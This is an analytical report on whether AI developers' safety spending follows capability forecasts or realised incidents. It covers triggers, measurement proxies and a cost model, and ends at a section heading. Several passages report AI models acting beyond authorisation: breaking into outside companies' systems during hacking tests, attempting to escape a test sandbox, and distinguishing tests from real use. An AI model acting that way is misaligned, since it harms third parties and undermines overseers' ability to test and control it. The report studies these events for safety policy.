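# Whether AI developers' safety spending responds to capability forecasts or to realised incidents

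## What does it mean to respond to a forecast or to an incident?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

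These companies build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns from a large amount of data. The company then trains it further for particular tasks, tests it, and may use it internally before releasing it to customers. At every stage, managers decide how much effort to put into preventing harm and whether to continue. Three outcomes reflect their decisions: safety investment, safeguards and restraint.

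Safety investment is the staff, computing power and money that a developer assigns to preventing harm from its models. The safety share is safety investment divided by all research and development investment, and it can fall even while safety investment grows. If a company doubles its safety staff from 50 to 100 while its total research staff grows from 500 to 2,000, its safety share, measured by staff, falls from 10% to 5%.

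Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm from a model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists the usual ones: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using monitors to block suspect answers, having people review flagged activity, having experts try to break the defences (red teaming), and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

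Restraint means delaying, limiting or cancelling the training, internal use or release of a model. OpenAI's post mentions releasing a model later, to fewer users, or with some features disabled. Restraint can occur independently of the other two outcomes, since a company can hold a model back without hiring anyone, or hire a hundred people and still release on schedule.

### The scale of triggers

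An AI developer might change its safety spending because of a prediction of what AI will be able to do, something that has already gone wrong, or many other kinds of news. A trigger is the piece of news that prompts a decision, and triggers can be ordered by how much has already happened.

1. A published forecast: a dated, public prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. The news in it is the forecast revision, meaning the change since the same source's previous forecast. A forecast that merely repeats the last one gives a company no fresh reason to act.
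2. A company's internal prediction. OpenAI runs capability tests while a model is still in training, which gives its staff an early view that outside forecasters lack. Outsiders seldom learn when a company formed such a prediction. OpenAI published one in June 2025: it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat.
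3. A capability evaluation: a test of what an existing model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
4. An incident confined to testing. A model acts outside its authorised limits, but the effects stay within the company's own systems.
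5. An incident that reaches outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* recounts.
6. Harm to people. Somebody loses money, health or life because of what a model did or helped a user to do.

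Some events fit more than one step. The Hugging Face break-in started as a capability evaluation and ended inside another company. The simplest rule is to place an event at the furthest step it reached, so this one counts as an incident that reached outsiders. But it was also news about capability, and OpenAI said it was sharing early findings partly to show what models could now do. A developer that tightened its controls that week might have been responding to the break-in or to the skill it revealed.

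An evaluation result is harder to distinguish from an incident confined to testing. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. That figure is an evaluation result if Anthropic designed the test to measure escape attempts, but each attempt was an incident if the test had some other purpose.

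### Three kinds of response

An anticipatory response is a change that a developer makes because of a forecast, published or internal, before the capability or the harm exists. In its 2025 post, OpenAI claimed to have responded this way. It said it had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on o3 and other models below the High level, and it rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI's prediction presumably drew on tests during training, which makes this a slightly less pure example of an anticipatory response.

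A threshold response is a change that a developer makes because an evaluation found a capability in an existing model, before the model has caused harm. It usually rests on a capability threshold, a measured level of capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the general form as "if-then commitments", in which protection Y must be in place if a model has capability X. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. A change also counts as a threshold response when tests only failed to rule a capability out, as in the bioweapon cases of 2025, because the developer measured a real model and acted on the result.

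An if-then commitment involves two separate decisions. The company first writes a rule requiring a safeguard once a model reaches a given capability level. This decision is anticipatory because none of its models has the capability yet. The company then adds the safeguard when a model reaches that level, which is a threshold response. Treating the two as one decision means either crediting a forecast with a safeguard that was added only after a test result, or overlooking that a forecast prompted the rule.

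A reactive response is a change that a developer makes because an incident has happened, even if the incident was confined to testing or harmed no one. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and resigned in autumn 2026, thinks this is how the company normally operates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he complains that OpenAI fixes problems once they emerge, and that this makes failures certain. Robinson was well placed to judge because he oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches, but he is only one insider. His view seems to conflict with the 2025 post on biology, though both could be right if OpenAI anticipates problems in biology and reacts to them elsewhere.

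Some decisions respond to both an incident and a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for asking the whole industry to slow down. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, as AI took a growing part in building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he treated as what safety engineers call a near miss, an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. He also predicted that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A record of that decision should list both the break-in and the forecast as triggers, and leave open which weighed more.

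### Four dates, and what counts as done

To tell the kinds of response apart, a researcher needs four dates for each change:

- the trigger: when the event happened and, if later, when the company learned of it;
- the decision: when somebody with authority approved the change;
- the execution: when the staff started work, the safeguard went live or the training stopped;
- the disclosure: when outsiders heard about it.

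Outsiders often learn of an incident only when it is disclosed, which can mislead them about what a developer was responding to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a case in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a cybersecurity test. Google made this public on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. If, hypothetically, Google had tightened its testing rules in July because of the break-ins, the change would have looked like a response to a forecast until September.

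A developer can also disclose the same change twice. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, takes these to be the same delay.

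The four dates also distinguish a pledge from a delivered change. A pledge has a decision date and a disclosure date but no execution date yet. In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that work with such evaluators had begun, so by the company's own account delivery started between those two dates. The same distinction applies to staff moves. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from capability work to safety-related teams, while the transfer of more than 100 others was still under way, so only the first group counts as delivered. The distinction matters because, as the governance researcher Jonas Schuett has argued, the high cost of pausing gives developers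 a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the November delay. Some critics had read earlier calls for a slowdown, from him and from OpenAI's chief executive, as an attempt to win over investors before the two companies' stock market listings, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Neither his statement nor the critics' interpretation is evidence of what caused the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm even the length of the delay, let alone the motive.

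Better evidence would be a dated budget or minutes, a safeguard whose design suits only one trigger, or findings from someone with access to internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for that kind of access, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". Without it, a stated reason should be reported as the company's own account.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a respected forecasting group announces in March that it has moved up by a year its forecast for when AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work. In April, a developer's own tests show that its newest model can find and exploit software flaws unaided. In May, a model under test gets onto the internet and into another company's server. In June, the developer doubles its safety staff from 60 to 120.

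Most newspaper readers would call this a reaction, because the incident came last. But all of these histories fit the same four months:

- The board approved 60 new posts in late March and recruitment took until June. The test and the incident changed nothing.
- The company's safety policy required a larger team once a model passed the threshold that the April test measured.
- Managers moved 60 engineers across from other teams within three weeks of the incident.
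- The board approved 30 posts in March and another 30 after the incident.
- A funding round let every department double in size. The safety share stayed where it was, and none of the three triggers had anything to do with it.

The first is an anticipatory response and the second is a threshold response. The transfers are reactive, the split approval is a mixture, and the funding round is not a response.

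Knowing when a decision was made can rule out triggers that came later, but it cannot confirm which earlier one was the cause. For example, minutes from 20 April showing approval of all 60 posts would rule out the May incident. They would not show that the forecast was the cause, since the April test might also have come before the meeting. Inferring causes from timing can mislead in either direction. Forecasts are so frequent that one precedes almost any decision, which makes it easy to mistake a reaction for anticipation. People who look only at the last event before the change are prone to the opposite mistake.

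The triggers may also share a cause. If models improved quickly over the winter, forecasters would bring their predicted dates forward, test scores would rise, and more incidents would occur during testing, all within a few months. The number of safety staff would then rise along with all three, whichever one the board was responding to.

The main question is whether the staff would have doubled by June without the May incident. Outside recruitment usually takes months and internal transfers can take weeks, so a team of newly recruited specialists suggests that the decision came before the incident. The incident would be a more likely cause if the sixty new staff were experts in containing models under test than if they were biologists. It would be a less likely cause if a rival saw the same forecast, had no incident and hired just as many people. Statistical tests can extend such comparisons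 to many companies and dates, if the data exist.

### Why the answer matters

Safeguards take time to build. Suppose the invented developer needs nine months to build a reliable defence against misuse of its model's hacking skills, and models able to do serious damage will reach the public in December. Work prompted by the March forecast finishes in December, work prompted by the April test in January, and work prompted by the May incident in February. A developer that waits for harm to people starts in December at the earliest and goes unprotected for nine months unless it withdraws the model. Robinson told AP that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". If so, a developer may learn a lesson from one model when its successor is already in use.

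Acting early also carries a risk, because the forecast may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. If a company prepares for acceleration and progress stalls, it has tied up people and computing power that it could have used elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A developer faces much the same choice.

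Safeguards introduced before they are needed may not be entirely wasted. OpenAI says that running its biology safeguards on weaker models helped it improve the systems and fix problems in human review. Forecasts can also underestimate progress. Bengio (2025) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that OpenAI's o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. A developer that timed its safeguards by those expectations would have introduced them too late.

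Under a threshold response, the developer acts once it measures a specified capability, without waiting for someone to be harmed. This depends on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The test result may also come too late. If the decisive test comes a few weeks before the planned release and the safeguard takes nine months to develop, the developer must either have started work earlier, based on a forecast, or hold the model back.

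## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and how can it be measured?

None of the leading AI developers is known to publish its total safety investment. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies. Anthropic has since made two disclosures that help a little. In September 2026 it published the fraction of its research computing that goes to safety, and in October it made its accounts public in order to sell shares. For other developers, and for earlier years, researchers have to rely on indirect measures such as job advertisements and published papers.

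### Anthropic's accounts

To list shares in the United States, a company must file a prospectus, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion. Its operating loss, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, shrank from $2.14 billion to $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge that reflected the company's rising valuation.

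Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed its S-1 filing closely on his blog, thezvi. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that headcount had grown by about 170% in a year, which implies roughly 2,000 employees in autumn 2025.

Anthropic's registration statement seems to have no separate line for safety spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, an article about a draft that Reuters reviewed in September, reports that Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. Press accounts of the public version give no figure either, although they are weaker evidence than the expense tables. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment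 to AI safety, but does not state how much it spends on safety.

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic admits to investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. Its managers therefore face a trade-off, even if outsiders cannot see how they settle it. Mowshowitz thinks the company was understating to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the prospectus's tone is a poor guide to the company's safety budget, and the same caution applies to statements meant for an audience that wants to hear about safety.

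Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment in the filing that could be mistaken for safety spending. The money is for work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies. It falls outside safety investment as defined here because studying effects such as unemployment does not make a model less likely to cause harm.

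### Why ordinary accounts hide safety spending

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are estimates from press reports and predate the prospectus. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch AI's dollar amounts.

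| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | not separated | 27% | 15% |

Safety is not one of the categories and would be hard to add, because safety spending is spread across all of them. A safety researcher's salary belongs under staff, and the cost of running her experiments belongs under research computing. The cost of running a misuse filter on every customer's request belongs under computing for customers. The fee for an outside firm hired to try to break the model's defences probably goes under "other".

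The draft prospectus also gives a rough check on Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's 2025 costs. Epoch AI's estimate for computing was close, at $6.8 billion compared with the $7.33 billion Anthropic reported. But its estimate for everything else was $2.9 billion, while the draft implies about $5.3 billion. Some of the gap may come from different accounting rules, and Epoch AI called these estimates somewhat speculative. Still, Epoch AI was furthest off on the costs that include salaries, which make up much of a safety team's cost.

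Less information is available about the other American developers. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. Knowing the supplier does not help establish how much of the computing was used for safety.

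Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta each report a single research and development total for the whole company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on "safety and security" since 2016. He was referring to policing Facebook, Instagram and the company's other social networks, not to making AI models safe.

### The share of computing power

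Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to publishing the share of spending that goes to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. The figure was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work included alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

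Anthropic calls these figures conservative. It counted projects that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company also said that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. Training a large model takes huge numbers of chips, while a team studying a model's internal workings may need only a few. A developer could therefore have 15% of its researchers working on safety and still report that only 6% of its computing goes to safety.

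The figure could also be too high. Anthropic sorted its own projects, and "evaluations" could include tests that any company would run before selling a product. The choice of week matters too, because large training runs start and stop, and a pause can raise the safety share without any increase in safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research computing, of which 6 go to safety and 50 to one pretraining run. If it stops the run and gives those chips to customers, research computing falls to 50 units and the safety share rises from 6% to 12%.

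A figure for a single week also cannot show whether the share responded to anything. The week fell in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, but without a figure for May or June we cannot tell whether the share had changed. Soni reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, and a series would be much more useful than the first number.

If research took 60% of Anthropic's computing costs, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 suggest, the 6% of that would come to about $320 million for the first half of 2026, or about $215 million if research took only 40%. Both figures apply one week's share to six months and leave out salaries, so they indicate an order of magnitude at best.

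The safety share of a company's research computing may leave out some safeguards. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and it screened every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or more than 20,000 in total. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, according to Business Today. If a company classes this kind of monitoring as a running cost, it could greatly expand its safeguards without changing the safety share of its research computing.

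Percentages from different organisations often have different denominators. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments require developers to devote a minimum share of computing to safety, such as 25%, and that outside auditors check it. It also proposes a 70% minimum for serving outside customers, so the 25% appears to be a share of all computing. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing only, and would be about 4% of the total if research took 60%. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% was a share of the computing it had secured by that date.

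A legal minimum would also give companies a reason to relabel their work. Dean and Larsen (2026) consider this risk in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes that each company keep a database of every computing job, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how many hours and with what model and data. The company would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but they think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That might be good enough to verify that a company had cut capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%, the figures in their example, but it would be much less useful for checking a safety share that is itself about 6%.

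### Counting people

Safety headcount is the number of employees whose main job is to prevent harm from models. It is a better measure than computing for staff-heavy research, but no developer publishes it regularly. Numbers tend to come out in interviews, in announcements, or when somebody resigns.

A count of safety staff depends heavily on who is included. It is too high if it includes lawyers, policy staff and customer-support moderators, and too low if it leaves out the security engineers who protect the model's weights or the product engineers who build misuse filters. Headcount also doesn't measure the resources each person has. Fifty researchers with plenty of chips can run experiments that would be impossible for a hundred without them.

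Even a rough figure for a company's total staff helps put its announcements in proportion. The transfer of more than 100 Anthropic engineers to safety-related teams, reported in autumn 2026, would involve about 2% of the company's staff. But outsiders cannot tell how large an increase this is without knowing how many people already worked on safety.

Job advertisements are available much more often. Companies publish them online, so anyone can save a copy every day and count the ones that mention alignment, red teaming or misuse. They also help show what prompts safety spending, because an advertisement usually appears soon after managers approve a position and months before anyone starts work, which makes it closer to the decision date than headcount is.

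A job advertisement shows only that a company intends to hire. The company may never fill the post, or may hire five people through one listing. Internal transfers may not be advertised at all, and because they are the quickest way to respond to an incident, a researcher who relied on advertisements would probably undercount reactive responses. Once "safety" becomes attractive to applicants, recruiters also have a reason to put the word in advertisements for ordinary engineering jobs.

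### Papers, tests and outside ratings

Researchers can also count what safety teams produce. Papers are the easiest to count because companies publish them throughout the year, with dates and authors' names. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and sorted them into nine approaches. They warned that companies have good reasons to keep some research private, since a detailed paper on blocking misuse could help people misuse a model.

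Unpublished research can bias estimates based on paper counts in either direction. Companies hide safety work that would help attackers, but they also hide capability work that would help competitors. Suppose a developer completes 100 studies in a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety studies and 22 of the other 90. Safety would account for 27% of its published papers but only 10% of its research. If the company became more secretive about capabilities the following year, its apparent safety share would rise even if its research stayed the same.

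Papers also appear late. A project might take six months and publication another three, so a burst of papers on containing AI agents in spring 2027 could reflect decisions made the previous summer. And counting papers gives a short note the same weight as a two-year project.

When a developer publishes a safety report with a new model, readers can count the evaluations in it. A longer list of tests may mean more effort, but an automated test can run overnight at little cost, while a study in which biologists work with a model for weeks takes far more money and planning. A simple count therefore favours developers that run many inexpensive tests. The depth of testing is more informative, including how many expert hours went into it, whether testers had access to a version without safeguards, and how long they had before release, but companies do not report these details consistently. Counts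 also depend on release schedules, because a developer that launches twice as many models will run more tests even if it examines each model less thoroughly.

Outside raters try to combine many such signs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts gives developers letter grades. It issued three editions between December 2024 and December 2025, too few to study what happened in the weeks after a particular incident. The experts also rely largely on what companies disclose, so a developer that documents its policies well may get a better grade than one that does more but publishes less. A grade can also change because the criteria changed. These ratings are useful for comparing companies' practices, but they do not measure spending.

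These proxies would be more convincing if they moved together. If job advertisements for safety roles rose in May, headcount in September and papers the following spring, that would suggest a real expansion that the company decided on before May. A rise in papers alone could just mean that the company had published a backlog of earlier work.

### When work labelled "safety" also raises capability

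All of these measures require someone to decide what counts as safety, which is often unclear. A model that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to do something its user never wanted, and is also a better product. The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and it then became part of what made chatbots commercially useful.

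Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and general capability in *Safetywashing*, a study of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that safety researchers used at the time. They collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Because a model that does well on one such test tends to do well on the others, the researchers could reduce each model's scores to a single number for general capability. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark followed that number.

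The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, more capable models generally scored better. A company could improve its score just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. On a test of dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, however, more capable models did worse because they knew more. Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

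This is good evidence about benchmarks but less direct evidence about budgets. A correlation across models does not prove that any particular safety project made a model more capable. Safety work can also be useful when it has a commercial benefit, just as better locks protect both a bank's customers and its profits. But commercial benefit makes safety investment harder to measure, because a company might have funded the same project anyway to improve its product. If so, neither a forecast nor an incident is needed to explain the spending.

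Anthropic counts work split evenly between safety and capability as capability, which is the cautious choice. But someone still has to judge whether a project is evenly split, and another company could classify the same project differently. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method. Anthropic's video for investors on its share-offering site also puts both kinds of work in a single chapter, called "Frontier and safety research".

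A researcher could deal with uncertainty about what counts as safety spending by giving two figures, one that counts only work with no obvious use except safety and another that also includes work with mixed purposes. If both rise after an incident, the apparent increase depends less on how projects are classified. If only the broader figure rises, the company may just have relabelled existing projects as safety work.

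### Level and share

Like safety staff numbers, safety spending can grow while its share of research spending falls. If a developer doubles its safety spending from $100 million to $200 million while its other research spending quadruples from $900 million to $3.6 billion, the safety share drops from 10% to 5.3%. To keep the share at 10%, the developer would have had to spend $400 million on safety.

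A company can double its safety budget while safety's share of its spending nearly halves. Which figure matters more depends on the work being funded. A method for detecting deception in a model may cost about the same to invent whether the company has 500 employees or 5,000, so the size of the safety budget is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford the research. But the work of reviewing AI agents' actions grows with the number of agents. If that number quadruples and the review budget only doubles, each action gets half as much scrutiny unless reviewing becomes cheaper.

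The difference between the amount a developer spends on safety and safety's share of its resources is especially important in an industry growing this fast. Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were 3.8 times those of a year earlier. If safety had kept a constant share of computing, spending on it would also have risen 3.8 times, without anyone giving safety a higher priority. The company's total headcount grew by about 170% over the year to September. If its safety team had only doubled in that time, the team's share of staff would have fallen, and the doubling would have been poor evidence that either a forecast or an incident had made Anthropic more concerned about safety.

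## Why would a company act before harm, and why might it wait?

Even complete accounts would not explain why a company raised its safety spending in one year and not in another. A simple model can help by showing what a developer would spend if it only wanted to keep its costs down, and how forecasts and incidents would change that amount.

### A model of safety spending

Suppose a developer spends S on safety each year. It expects r incidents a year, and each would cause damage L if the company had no safeguards. The company pays only a share of the damage, λ, while customers, bystanders or the state absorb the rest. Its total cost is its spending plus the loss it expects to bear:

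S + λrL·exp(−kS)

The term exp(−kS) is the fraction of the damage that remains after the company has spent S, and k measures how effective the spending is. Returns diminish, because each extra dollar removes the same proportion of a smaller remaining loss. At any level of spending, one more dollar saves kλrL·exp(−kS) dollars of expected loss. The company should keep spending until that saving falls to exactly one dollar, so that kλrL·exp(−kS) = 1. Solving for S gives the cheapest level of spending:

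S* = ln(kλrL)/k

This holds when kλrL is above 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the company spends nothing.

In an invented example, a company expects one incident every twenty years (r = 0.05), which would cause $10 billion of damage (L), and the company would pay 40% of that (λ). Without safeguards, its expected loss is $200 million a year. If 1/k is $50 million, each $50 million of spending removes about 63% of the remaining damage. Then kλrL is 4, and S* is $50 million × ln 4, or about $69 million a year.

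A forecast affects S* mainly through r. If managers read that AI will soon be much better at hacking and conclude that incidents will be twice as frequent, S* rises by (ln 2)/k, or 0.69/k. In the example, that is $35 million.

An incident can change r too, but it may also change λ, because courts might hold the company responsible or customers might leave. Doubling λ has the same effect on spending as doubling r, because only their product matters. If a budget rises after an incident, a researcher cannot tell from the budget alone whether managers now think incidents are more likely or expect them to cost the company more.

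An incident can also raise spending by drawing managers' attention to a risk they had neglected. In the example, managers who gave the risk a quarter of its proper weight would act as if r were 0.0125. kλrL would then be 1, and they would spend nothing. If an incident led them to give the risk its full weight, they would spend $69 million, although the danger had not changed. Such neglect is plausible. The law article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) notes that people tend to underinsure against rare catastrophes, and counts overconfidence among the biases of the young AI industry.

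In this model, a company's safety share can fall even when the company responds fully to greater danger. If its expected losses and its research spending both grew 3.8 times, S* would rise only from $69 million to $136 million, and the safety share would fall by almost half. This assumes that k stays the same, which is unlikely for work that grows with the number of AI agents.

### Learning from an incident

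No developer knows the true rate of incidents, and statisticians often describe such uncertainty with a gamma distribution. Gamma(0.5, 10) roughly means that a company's belief is as if it had seen half an incident in ten years, so its expected rate is 0.5/10, or 0.05 a year. To update the belief, the company adds new incidents to the first number and years of observation to the second. One incident in one year gives Gamma(1.5, 11), which raises the expected rate to 1.5/11, or about 0.136 a year.

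A company with more evidence might start from Gamma(5, 100), which also has an expected rate of 0.05. The same incident raises that rate only to 6/101, or about 0.059.

| News | New expected rate | Change in S* | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast doubles the rate | 0.100 | +0.69/k | +$35 million |
| One incident in a year, starting from Gamma(0.5, 10) | 0.136 | +1.00/k | +$50 million |
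| One incident in a year, starting from Gamma(5, 100) | 0.059 | +0.17/k | +$9 million |
| A year without incidents, starting from Gamma(0.5, 10) | 0.045 | −0.10/k | −$5 million |

The company with the weaker belief had already set its budget by forecasts, but it still raises its spending more after one incident than after a forecast that doubles the danger. A reaction to an incident therefore does not by itself show that a developer had ignored forecasts. A small reaction does not show indifference either, because the company may have expected an incident sooner or later.

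An unusually large reaction to an incident would be better evidence that the company had neglected safety earlier, but an outsider couldn't recognise one without knowing how confident the company had been. A written estimate from before the incident would help.

These figures assume that the incident rate is constant and that spending reduces the damage from incidents, not their frequency. If spending prevented incidents, one that happened despite the safeguards would be slightly stronger evidence of a high underlying rate, and the weaker belief would move to about 0.146. The assumption of a constant rate matters more, because ten years without incidents from weak models are little evidence of the risk in the next year with a strong one.

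In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, people estimate the chance of a crisis only from how often crises have happened, so their estimate falls whenever there is no crisis. If it fell by a tenth each year, it would drop from 5% to 1.7% over ten years without a crisis, even if the true risk was rising. Someone who understood what was driving the risk might avoid this mistake. A company that uses capability forecasts is in effect trying to avoid it, by estimating how the rate of crises will change before incidents reveal the change.

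An evaluation can also change the expected incident rate without any harm occurring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The incident rate would be 0.21 if it can and 0.01 if it cannot, so the expected rate is again 0.05. Before the test, the company spends $69 million. S* rises to $141 million if a reliable test finds the capability and falls to zero if the test rules it out. A sudden change in spending at a capability threshold can therefore be rational.

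### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

A company may wait because it cannot recover money spent on a safeguard it never needs. So far we have assumed that the company could change its spending at any time and that the money took effect at once. Under those assumptions it would have no reason to wait, since it could reverse any decision that turned out to be wrong.

Suppose one safeguard blocks hacking misuse and another blocks biological misuse, and each costs $50 million. In six months, tests will show which one, if either, a new model needs. There is a 40% chance it needs the first, a 40% chance it needs the second and a 20% chance it needs neither. Building both now costs $100 million. Waiting for the tests and building only what is needed costs $40 million on average, or $60 million less.

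Waiting leaves the company in the example without protection for six more months. The company would bear $4 billion of the damage from an incident, so waiting is cheaper as long as early safeguards would lower the chance of an incident in that time by less than 1.5 percentage points. At a constant rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of an incident in six months is about 2.5%, so building early would be worth the money only if the safeguards prevented more than 60% of incidents.

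The case for acting early is stronger if safeguards take time to build and models improve quickly. Suppose each safeguard takes nine months to build and the incident rate doubles every six months. A company that starts building safeguards now has them in place from month nine, rather than month fifteen if it waits for the tests. The chance of an incident during those six months is about 10%, so starting now is worth the expense even if the safeguards prevent only one incident in six.

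A late start can also be hard to make up for. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger from every later model. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a developer that puts 5% of its computing into safety for a year lowers later risk by about 64%. But quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. By the same formula, doing a year's safety research in three months would take 49 times the 5% share, or 245% of the developer's computing. The formula assumes that research is equally productive at every stage. If stronger models turn out to be much better at safety research, some of the work would take less computing later.

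Trout describes AI as a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which changing a technology is expensive by the time its harms are clear. The dilemma is closely related to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. A developer can reduce the problem by starting with measures that are useful whatever the danger turns out to be, such as protecting the model's weights, and adding specialised filters once tests show which ones it needs. It can therefore spend early on general measures even while it is uncertain about the forecast.

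A company can also act before harm occurs by limiting how widely it uses or releases AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a business that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but it also needs wider access to the business's systems, so a break-in does more damage. When potential losses are high, the business may do best to use AI less as it becomes more capable. If Choi's measure of breach losses is 4 and the business's readiness to use AI is 5, the best level of use falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4. It returns to 3 when capability reaches 9, because productivity gains then outweigh the extra risk. This result disappears if the business can limit the AI's access. A developer could make a similar calculation when it decides how many customers should get a new model.

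### Racing against rivals

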